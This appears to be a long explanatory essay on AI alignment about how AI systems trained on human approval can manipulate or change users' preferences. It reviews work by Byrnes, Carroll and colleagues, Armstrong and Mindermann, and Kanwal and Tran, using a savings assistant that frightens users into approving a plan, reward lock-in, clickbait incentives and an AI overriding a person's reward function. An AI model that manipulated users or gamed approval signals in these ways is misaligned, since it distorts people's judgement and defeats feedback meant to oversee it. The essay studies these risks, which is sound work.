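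That reply seems right. The overlap in methods also doesn't make every use of them legitimate. Some people in the debate about nudges argue that a surgeon has to present the odds in some way, as 90% survival or 10% mortality, so choosing one deliberately can't be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Likewise, every explanation leaves something out, but an assistant may still be wrong to omit the withdrawal penalty to avoid losing a thumbs-up.

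### Five ways to draw the line

AI researchers have looked for criteria a machine could apply. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews several and finds that none solves the problem. The savings pitches help show why.

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, suggested penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values after it acts and what those values would have been if it had done nothing. He offered this as a stopgap and admitted it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want. Harms answered that his penalty applies to people's ultimate values, not their plans. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs to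 make him care more about them.

Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection, though he still doesn't know how to give an AI such an abstract goal. It's also unclear how the distinction applies to the frightening pitch. A single sentence about heating could make the user think that poverty is more likely, which changes a belief and perhaps a plan, and also make them care more about comfort in old age than about a trip next summer, which changes a value.

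One proposal judges an AI's influence by what the person would decide with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The AI counsels people when it moves them towards that decision and manipulates them when it moves them away. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but doubts that such reflection has a definite result. A person with infinite time to think might go mad, for example. The pair of pitches raises a different problem. The plan suits the user, who would presumably choose it after long reflection, so the criterion would classify both pitches as good counsel, including the frightening one.

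**Indifference to what the person ends up wanting.** An AI could provide relevant information without trying to bring about any particular decision. This separates the pitches, because an assistant that doesn't care whether the user says yes has no reason to frighten them. Byrnes agrees that it fits people's intuitions well. But he wants advanced AI to explain surprising and important truths, and he doesn't believe it can do so without caring whether people understand. A good explainer notices the listener's confusion and looks for ways to clear it up. Because beliefs and desires affect each other, such an explainer also influences what the listener will want.

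One commenter suggested that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they fully understood an argument and still dismissed it, the AI would leave them alone. That would suit a savings assistant, but not one that learns only from thumbs-ups, because an assistant whose reward depends on the user's verdict isn't indifferent to it.

**Low impact.** Changing someone's goals tends to have large consequences, so penalizing large consequences might discourage manipulation. But Byrnes points out that good advice can change goals too. In this example, both pitches lock up the same money for ten years. Armstrong also doubts that anyone can define low impact without saying which effects matter to people, because for any action, some utility function ranks it as the worst the AI could have taken.

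Armstrong proposed testing **whether the person's final values depend on the AI's initial ones**. Suppose the savings assistant scores 10 for satisfying a user who wants the locked plan and 1 for satisfying a user who wants easy access to their money. Designers could swap the two scores and see whether users end up with different wishes. The swap should make no difference if the assistant has no influence over what users want, so if their wishes do change, the assistant has been steering them towards whichever wish scores higher.

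Armstrong also found a weakness in the test. An AI might do best by making people agree with anything it suggests. It would have this incentive under many different sets of scores, so people's final values would be the same each time and the test would miss the manipulation. The test can therefore expose an AI that pushes people towards one particular wish, but it can't show that an AI leaves people's judgement intact.

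### Does manipulation have a precise definition?

Byrnes suspects the problem lies in the concept itself. He thinks people intuitively treat a person's will as the start of a chain of causes. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and see the person who pressed it as his instrument. If nobody interfered, people trace the action back to the person who pressed the button.

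People's wants have causes. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people want food, and their deepest aims also depend on biology and circumstances. The better an observer can predict someone, the harder it is to say where that person's own will begins. An advanced AI could predict how anything it said, or didn't say, would change what a person went on to want.

Byrnes adds that the word "manipulation" partly expresses disapproval. People tend to call an influence "counsel" or "inspiration" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. He worries that an AI with a strong goal of its own and a rule against manipulation might slowly shift people's norms towards its goal while classing each step as helpful advice.

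A "True Name" is a definition exact enough to hold up when a powerful AI looks for ways around it. He currently guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or at least none useful for AI safety. He says the same of related ideas such as empowerment and obedience.

Some commenters thought he was giving up too much. One described deception without mentioning free will, as one party spreading falsehoods or half-truths and another acting on the resulting false beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Another pointed out that a thermostat-like system can control for something without any uncaused will, so at least part of what people mean by "wanting" has a sound basis.

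These replies limit the argument. A defender of a trickery account can say that the savings assistant has made someone more afraid than the evidence warrants without assuming that choices are uncaused. But the defender still needs a standard for how much fear is warranted, and Byrnes's point about approval and disapproval applies to that standard. For example, two financial advisers could agree on every probability and still disagree about how frightening poverty in old age ought to be.

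In a comment on Byrnes's essay, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gave a more general reason to expect that a definition exists. He assumes that a general intelligence solves hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones and passing these to different parts of itself. One part could often reach its own subgoal more easily by taking over another part, but a mind whose parts kept doing this would never finish anything complicated. So any working general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different intelligences would find much the same solution. He admits that this argument is frustrating because it doesn't identify the solution.

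Byrnes replied with the example of someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out. Only the dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time, but that would ruin the sweater. People don't solve this by giving up the wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain has no separate module for drying sweaters, and the wish to look nice stays in the background while the person works on the problem. Wentworth answered that the real danger is a subgoal taking attention away from everything else, as happens when people get so absorbed in a task that they forget its purpose. Byrnes considers this an ordinary error that people notice afterwards and learn to avoid.

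Another commenter offered a better example for Wentworth's side. A person who needs to buy food may tie a string around their finger as a reminder, but won't consider making themselves vomit so they'll be hungrier and buy more. People try to influence their own future behavior all the time, and they seem to have a sense of which ways of doing so are acceptable.

Even if Wentworth is right, his argument may not help users much. The parts of one mind serve the same larger goal and fail together if they undermine each other, but a savings assistant can mislead its user and still get a thumbs-up. To protect users, whatever stops the parts of an AI from manipulating each other would also have to stop the AI from manipulating people, and nothing in his argument suggests that it would.

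### What a learner can use without a sharp definition

Some cases are clearly manipulation and others clearly are not, even though the boundary is blurred. Armstrong thinks that designers could ban some extreme practices, and that an AI whose values are close to ours would need to manipulate us less. Anne Barnhill argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that made people complain of manipulation, and ask whether it is a problem, than to agree on a definition. For the savings assistant, this could mean rules against hiding the withdrawal penalty, inventing deadlines or using a record of someone's anxieties to choose a pitch.

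Banning one form of manipulation can lead an AI to learn another. When a judge model removed false booking claims from the training data in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One of Armstrong's readers preferred to specify what an AI may do, as security engineers do when they block everything that isn't on an approved list. Under such a rule, a savings assistant might have to present the fees, likely returns and penalties of several options in a fixed format, and then only answer questions. It would be less helpful to users who needed encouragement but would have fewer ways to frighten them.

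Users could also say in advance which influences they accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social network could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Abram Demski uses a principle from the philosophy of belief to draw a related distinction. He considers a change of mind legitimate if people would trust their later opinion over their current one. Many people don't want to try heroin, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the judgement they would have afterwards. Demski acknowledges that he has named the distinction without fully explaining it.

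This idea handles the savings pitches well. Before the conversation, most users would probably say they trust the decision they will make after reading about the fees, but not the one they will make after someone has scared them. It matters that they are asked beforehand, because a person who has been brainwashed may be delighted about it afterwards. But advance consent isn't a complete answer. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that people who agree to coaching or therapy sometimes conclude later that the coach or therapist manipulated them.

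Developers can also use human judgements of individual conversations, both as evidence and in training. Byrnes expects many people who work on language models to see this as the obvious solution. He worries that an AI could gradually change the culture those judgements come from. This is a serious objection to relying on them indefinitely with a very capable AI, but a much weaker objection to using them to check a savings assistant today.

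A developer could also test what users understood. One of Armstrong's readers suggested measuring understanding by how well people can predict things. After the conversation, the assistant could ask what would happen if the user withdrew the money in year three, and what the same money would earn in an ordinary account. The second question guards against the slot-machine problem, where someone learns the truth about only one option. A user who had heard the clear explanation should do well, while one who had heard only about cold winters would have to guess. The test would therefore distinguish two users who gave the same thumbs-up. But if the developer then rewarded the assistant for users' correct answers, the assistant could learn to teach users those answers and frighten them about everything else.

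## Whose preferences count when the AI's influence changes them?

Suppose the frightening pitch changes the user permanently. Before the pitch, they cared most about travelling while they were young. A year later they care most about security, no longer feel afraid, and are glad the assistant spoke to them as it did. Their thumbs-up now accurately reflects their preference. But they wanted something else when they first opened the app, and we cannot determine which preference the assistant should have served by measuring preferences more accurately.

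Chatbots can change people's values as well as their opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a control condition with conversations that made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient. The shifts in how immoral they judged a violation to be were still present two weeks later, although their wish to punish it changed less consistently. That is too long for a passing mood, but it doesn't show that such changes last for years.

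### A reward function that depends on the person

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that scores every step. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Its two main parts are

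$$P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_\theta(s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, $a$ is the AI's action, and the primes mark the next step. The left-hand part means an action can change the person as well as the world. The right-hand part means the score for a step depends on which version of the person gives it. A calm user can also rate what the assistant should do if they panic, and may rate it differently than they would while panicking.

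Cognitive states include moods and beliefs, so a person's reward function can change without their values changing. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because they're full, for example, hasn't changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept this imprecision because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate preferences from everything else that affects a rating.

If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and designers have to decide whose ratings count. They can't avoid this decision by writing a single reward function that takes $\theta$ as an input, because they would still have to choose which version of the person rates each step.

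### When does it pay to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist?

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with them at −100. As a believer, he rates a step without them at −100 and a step with them at 100.

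Suppose the AI adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each moment. The first step of influence scores -100, because natural Bob still gives the rating, and each later step scores 100. Over $H$ steps, constant influence therefore totals $-100 + 100(H-1)$, while leaving Bob alone totals $10H$. The table compares these totals with those that Bob's initial and final selves would give.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Influence, rated by Bob at each moment | Influence, rated by initial Bob | Influence, rated by final Bob |
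|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him over three or more steps if each step is judged by his ratings at that moment. It never scores higher if every step is judged by his initial ratings. It scores higher even over a single step if judged by his final ratings, because the AI has changed Bob into someone who approves of what it just did.

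### Trusting the present, the end or the beginning

Carroll and colleagues call the sum of moment-by-moment ratings real-time reward. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to maximising it, since they count each click as it happens. This objective has some appeal because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it.

A defender of real-time reward could argue that the AI should convert Bob because, if his numbers are correct, he gains more than he loses. This assumes that Bob's ratings before and after conversion share a scale, and readers of *Heroin model* had already questioned that kind of comparison. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence earns more reward only because it raises the person's ratings. A person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they rate both 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. They prefer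 inaction both before and after being influenced, yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, whereas influencing them until the last step earns 185.

If natural Bob minds his conversion so much, perhaps he should rate it at −10,000. But believing Bob could then raise his own ratings to outweigh that, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

Final reward scores the whole sequence by the preferences the person has at the end. One reason to do this is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. Standard RLHF resembles this objective because raters compare answers they have already read. However, the person's earlier preferences don't count, so an AI can gain from any change that makes the person approve in the end.

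Initial reward uses the person's preferences at the start. Developers would approximate it if they learned a reward model once and then trained a chatbot against that model over long simulated conversations. This can be unsafe even though the AI can't gain by changing ratings it already has. If Bob believes the theories when the designers learn his reward function, the AI will keep him believing them, and if he later drops them by himself, it will lead him back to them.

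Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning Bob's preferences every month might not end it, because a believer will ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot could likewise reinforce the unhealthy thinking that a client endorsed on the first day, even if the client would otherwise have come to question it.

Optimizing initial reward can also lead an AI to change the preferences that reward is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though his AI could motivate him to, and he would hate life as a poet once he was living it. The AI should get him writing and keep him writing indefinitely if it goes by the ratings he gives before he starts, even though he would rate every step at −10 once he was writing.

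Maximizing final reward is also bad for Derek. The best policy under this objective is to push him to write until the last step and then stop, presumably so that he is ambitious again by the end and approves of it all.

### Influence compared with what?

To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know what they would have been like without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, in which the AI never acts. A policy influences the person if it changes how likely they are to go through each possible sequence of cognitive states. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

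This definition also covers accidental influence. If designers rewarded an AI only for behaving at random, and this happened to change people, the objective would count as creating an incentive for influence. This breadth seems sensible, since a user whose values have shifted is affected whether or not the shift helped the AI.

But inaction is hard to define for a system whose job is to respond. In an example about news, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks by readers' votes would probably show it anyway. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

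With a baseline in place, designers can consider objectives that use it. The paper compares eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | It can pay to turn people into someone who gives higher ratings | Recommender systems that learn to collect clicks over time |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Any change is fine if the changed person approves | RLHF, where raters judge finished answers |
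| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | Lock-in, or a life the later person hates | Learning a reward model once, then training against it over long conversations |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Bad influence if that person would have wanted it, and no help in improving on that course | An earlier method by Carroll and others for recommender systems |
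| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction | New in the paper |
| Myopic reward | The current person, for the next step only | Clickbait and flattery | Recommender systems that look one item ahead; RLHF on single answers |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still change the person | Proposals to correct for people's biases |
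| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction | New in the paper |

The methods in the last column are approximate matches, and RLHF appears twice because it depends on what we count as a step.

Natural-shifts reward uses much the same idea as the counterfactual remedy for riggable learning. This reward avoids lock-in, because people's views develop even without an AI. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if the AI had left him alone, so the objective still rewards the AI for pushing him into poetry.

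### Why a short-sighted AI still serves clickbait

Myopic reward is meant to remove influence by making the AI ignore the future. Researchers had disagreed about whether this works. Some recommended short horizons, while others gave examples of harmful influence over a single step. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon: it gives the AI time for kinds of influence that take many steps, gives it longer to benefit from them, and makes more of their delayed downsides count.

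One of their constructed examples shows all three. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. With a horizon of one step, the AI can't complete the change. With two to five steps it can, but it would score less than by doing nothing. Influence scores more for horizons of six to fifteen steps, and from sixteen onwards the later losses outweigh the gains.

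Carroll and colleagues consider a simplified case in which an AI that maximises real-time reward can change a person once, permanently and with predictable results. They prove that if life after the change brings a higher average reward than any course without it, the AI will make the change whenever its horizon is long enough, because the extra reward keeps accumulating.

Clickbait follows the opposite pattern. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust, which lowers the reward from later recommendations. A learner that plans only one step ahead counts the click but not the lost trust, so it picks the misleading headline. The reader's loss of trust is a side effect that the learner doesn't need to plan. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show ordinary news until the last step and then clickbait, because by then no later reward depends on the reader's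 trust.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Longer horizons could also let a recommender system discover how to make people addicted, because doing so takes more than one step. Carroll and colleagues say it's still unclear whether real systems learn such strategies.

A system can also look ahead while appearing to make only one choice at a time. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how much the user would watch over the whole session. If a system like that keeps retraining on the results of its own choices, it can in principle learn the same policy as one that plans the session in advance. A savings assistant that chose each sentence by the chance of a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation would also, in effect, be looking ahead.

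### A veto for every self

Unambiguous desirability doesn't require the AI to avoid influence. It requires every version of the person to rate the AI's policy $\pi$ at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ would expect from policy $\pi$. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if it is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

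The paper illustrates this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would then prefer the chosen career. Both the future cook and the future teacher would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the rule allows the AI to argue for either career. But it gives no basis for choosing between them, which leaves the AI to decide which career and preferences Taylor ends up with.

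Such agreement is rare in the paper's other examples. Carroll and colleagues work out every objective for five examples. Under unambiguous desirability, the AI does nothing, or shows ordinary news, in four of them. Under constrained real-time reward, it does so in all five.

The rule lets the AI act only in the drinking-water example. Charlie drinks one unit a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the rule permits the AI to scare him. Yet Charlie's rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries and misses a higher target. Each version of him compares amounts of water, and his anxiety seems not to count because it is the same on both sides of the comparison.

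Carroll and colleagues say their rule guarantees no harm to any self, but this example makes that hard to accept. The rule could also allow a frightening savings pitch if a user saves less than they mean to and the fear gets them to save the intended amount. The calm user could veto the pitch only if their reward function penalized the fear itself.

### Is there no good objective?

The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Its worked examples support this, but they are small and invented, so they can show that an objective sometimes fails but not how often it would fail with real users. Another objective could also succeed where these eight fail.

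A stronger argument uses the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when her AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she is energised, she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired. The possible actions, the ratings and the way she changes are exactly the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only these three things must treat the two alike.

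Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the cases by including facts the numbers leave out, such as that conspiracy theories are generally false. But they doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system that talks to all sorts of people about anything, and deciding what is relevant already requires a view about which influence is good. This seems right, and it applies even to an AI that knows perfectly what each version of a person wants, as the paper's analysis assumes.

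The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends through changes of heart without a theory of whose preferences count. An AI might likewise make acceptable compromises even if no one has proved them optimal.

### The earlier self, the later self and the ideal one

The earlier self's preferences can be bad guides, even though they may seem to have priority because the AI hasn't influenced them yet. Parfit's reluctant poet is one case, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects others. Aristotle argued that moral education should shape what people desire. Feminist and critical race scholars refuse to take preferences about work or obedience at face value where inequality has formed them. An AI that deferred to those earlier preferences would help preserve the results of that inequality.

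The later self knows what the new life is like, but the influence it is judging may have produced its approval. Some philosophers avoid choosing between the earlier and later selves by appealing to an ideal judge, whom Richard Brandt described as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Roderick Firth went further and required omniscience. But nobody can consult such a judge about an actual decision, such as whether to adopt a savings plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, has the same problem.

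There may be no single correct way to weigh a person's selves against each other. Carroll and colleagues take this possibility seriously, citing Parfit, L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew in support. All eight objectives also assume that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, which philosophers dispute.

Another approach is to judge a change in preferences by how it came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from changes it might ignore. If someone's later answers reflect more careful thought, the AI should give them more weight. If the answers vary at random, training should be robust to the noise. If the person hasn't formed a stable view, the AI should present more cases before settling on one. These distinctions are harder to apply when the AI supplied the considerations the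 person thought about.

In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier to mark a user's values as distorted only if the user blamed the AI for the change, for example by later saying they felt "talked into" a moral position. Regretting an action wasn't enough, and neither was a change that the user credited to a therapist. This avoids flagging people who have simply refined their values. But because it relies on users to complain later, it misses anyone who, like believing Bob, is content with what the AI did.

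### Limiting how far an AI may move someone

An AI's influence may build up over a long relationship, though much of this discussion assumes it is an occasional event. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that people will see an AI more as a companion than a tool when it remembers them and acts for them. The user's preferences would then develop partly through the relationship, so there might be no independent preferences for the AI to match. Kirk and colleagues point out that most research on how people respond to computers covers only single sessions, which leaves little evidence about influence over months.

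Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape what people want, and they think designers should govern the process. They object that unambiguous desirability is likely to recommend inaction in most real situations, because inaction always passes the test. This slightly overstates the problem, since the rule rejects inaction whenever every self would accept something better, as in Taylor's case. But they are probably right that this seldom happens.

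They propose that an AI should improve a person's estimated well-being within five limits. It should avoid setting the person's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, and the person should endorse the course of events when looking back. It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. The remaining limit restricts the amount of influence. At each step $t$, it measures the distance

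$$\Delta_t = d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\; E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. Neither the distance at any step nor the total over all steps may exceed a fixed maximum.

Together these limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate and a nudge to exercise needn't do that to Diana's. The rule about looking back would also protect Derek, at least if someone asked him while he was living as a poet. A frightening savings pitch might violate the limits by moving the user too far in one conversation or by exaggerating the risk of poverty.

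The proposal has not been tested experimentally and gives no values for the limits. Its formula for influence compares averages, so it can miss large changes in preferences. If an assistant were equally likely to make a user much more cautious or much more reckless, the expected preference could stay the same, and $\Delta_t$ would be zero. The chess player's swap passed the test for unriggability for the same reason.

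Kanwal and Tran also need a baseline, which they think should depend on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be what a human tutor would have done. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works poorly when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. If a user can't save money because they gamble, an assistant that had to keep their preferences close to where they were heading would help preserve the gambling.

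## Can a model of human psychology correct the inference?

Fear can change what people approve without changing what they want. A user may want easy access to their money both before the frightening pitch and a week later, but approve a ten-year plan only while they are scared. The assistant misreads this approval because the Boltzmann rule has no term for the AI's influence on the person judging it. The proposed fix is to add such a term, so that approval obtained through influence gets little weight.

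### Approval as weaker evidence

The human model now has to give the probability of each response for every combination of what the user wants and what the assistant did. Write $w$ for what the user wants, $a$ for the assistant's action and $c$ for the user's response. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(w \mid c, a) = \frac{P(c \mid w, a)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(c \mid w', a)\,P(w')}$$

The action affects the response but not the prior, $P(w)$, because the model treats the user's preference as settled before the assistant speaks.

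As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that the user wants the plan. It makes the frightening pitch and gets a thumbs-up. A naive human model ignores the pitch and puts the chance of a thumbs-up at 0.9 if the user wants the plan and 0.1 if they don't. The assistant concludes that the user probably wants the plan:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

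A better model allows for fear. Frightened people mostly approve whatever they want, so it puts the two chances at 0.95 and 0.85:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.85 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.19}{0.87} \approx 0.22$$

The same thumbs-up now barely changes the estimate. The table also includes the case where the assistant considers the two models equally likely, and shows what it would conclude from a thumbs-down.

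| Human model | Chance of approval if the user wants the plan | Chance of approval if not | Estimate after thumbs-up | Estimate after thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the pitch | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Allows for fear | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.925 | 0.475 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The 0.33 in the bottom row is well below the midpoint between 0.69 and 0.22 because the thumbs-up is also evidence about which model is right. It had an 87% chance under the model that allows for fear and only a 26% chance under the naive one, so observing it raises the probability of the fear model from 50% to 77%. An assistant that only suspects its pitch worked through fear is therefore much more cautious than one that has never considered the possibility.

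The better model also removes a reason to frighten people. If the assistant knows that 87% of frightened users approve but still interprets each tap with the naive model, it can expect the pitch to raise its estimate from 0.2 to about 0.61 on average. It then gains by frightening users if it finds the plan easy to deliver. With the better model, the expected estimate stays at 0.2. The assistant even has a reason to prefer the plain explanation, because calm users' answers are more informative. If the naive model's figures are right for calm users, their answers move the estimate to 0.69 or 0.03, while frightened users' answers move it only to 0.22 or 0.08.

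A model of human psychology can correct the inference only if the assistant's score depends on its estimate of what the user wants. If developers reward it directly for thumbs-ups, the frightening pitch still wins 87% to 26%, however well the assistant understands why.

The corrected human model for the heroin case is a stronger version of the same repair, because it treats the craving as no evidence at all. The only useful evidence is then that the person avoids the drug when left alone, which suggests that they simply dislike heroin.

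### Why ratings can't supply the model

The result in the example depended entirely on the figures of 0.95 and 0.85, which the designers have to obtain somehow. They might run an experiment in which a random half of the users hear the plain explanation and the rest hear the frightening pitch. Suppose 26% of the users who hear the plain explanation approve, and 87% of those who hear the frightening pitch do.

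We would expect these approval rates if 20% of users want the plan and fear pushes most of the others into approving it. We would also expect them if ratings are equally reliable in both groups, and 20% of calm users but about 96% of frightened users want the plan. A larger experiment would measure the two approval rates more precisely but couldn't tell these explanations apart. The random assignment shows that fear caused the extra approval, but not whether it distorted the users' judgement or gave them a reason to want the plan.

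Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty is general. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume that the learner can already predict exactly what the person would do in any situation, so it only has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

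Any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. So whatever the AI does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Watching the person in more situations can't help, because the AI already knows what they would do in all of them.

Scientists face similar ties between theories all the time and usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. By this measure, three absurd accounts of a person are about as simple as any account can be:

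- The person wants nothing. Every outcome is worth zero to them, and their planner produces their actual behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Each action they take is worth 1, every other action is worth 0, and they always pick the most valuable action available.
- The person hates everything they do. Each action they take is worth −1, the alternatives are worth 0, and they always pick the worst action available.

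The three accounts above are simple because each can be built from any correct account of a person, however sensible. Running that account's planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three. None of them can therefore be much longer than the shortest account that fits the behaviour.

An AI that adopted the second account would be as unable to recognise manipulation as the one in the heroin model.

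A sensible account of a person has to contain much more detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and it would have to describe many other biases in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it, because a proof would need a precise definition of "sensible", which researchers are still looking for.

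Even if simplicity favoured sensible accounts, it couldn't distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the person's values and replace their planner with one that pursues the reverse of whatever reward function it receives, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The program is hardly any longer. An assistant would then have no reason to prefer the account in which users dislike poverty to the one in which they want it and keep failing to achieve it.

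The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true account of human beings takes a single character to write. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that need only short programs for basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign. This restriction seems fair, since anyone designing a language to favor the true account would already have to know that account. They also consider counting running time, which doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three absurd accounts, but mixtures of them would probably survive.

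### Recognising an override

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann ask how an AI could tell that it had overridden someone's reward function instead of serving it. Their examples of overriding range from manipulative advertisements to drug injections and brain surgery. They consider a person who does what is best by their own reward function in an ordinary state, but pursues a different reward function chosen by the AI in an overridden state.

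Three explanations fit the behaviour of this person:

- They are rational in both states but want different things in each.
- The override switched off their judgement, and by coincidence it made them pursue what they want in that state anyway.
- They want the same thing in both states, and the override makes them act against it.

Most people would give the third explanation of a forced injection. Under that explanation, the AI can measure the harm as regret, the difference between how well the person could have done by their own reward function and how well they do. Armstrong and Mindermann count an action as an override if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret.

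The frightening pitch would count as overriding the user whose roof may need repairs, because it leads them to lock away money they want to keep within reach. It might not count as overriding a user whom the plan suits. The measure therefore detects bad results more readily than bad methods. It also has no natural zero point, so even an AI that only fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them.

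The larger difficulty is that the measure works only if the AI has already chosen the third explanation. If the AI chooses the first, the person in the overridden state has no regret, so the measure detects no problem.

The AI may still override the person even if it considers the third explanation far more likely. Suppose it gives that explanation a probability of 99% and the first explanation 1%. Leaving the person alone is worth 5 under both. Overriding them is worth 4.9 under the third explanation, because it does them little harm, and 100 under the first, because the AI can choose a new aim that is very easy to satisfy. Overriding them then has an expected value of about 5.9, so the AI does it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward would be so large.

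The incentive is stronger if the person isn't fully rational, because the AI can then improve on their behaviour by turning them into someone who pursues their own aims perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination, which would count against changing the person in this way.

### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

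People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a reasonable way of pursuing one. A designer could try to identify these assumptions and give them to an AI.

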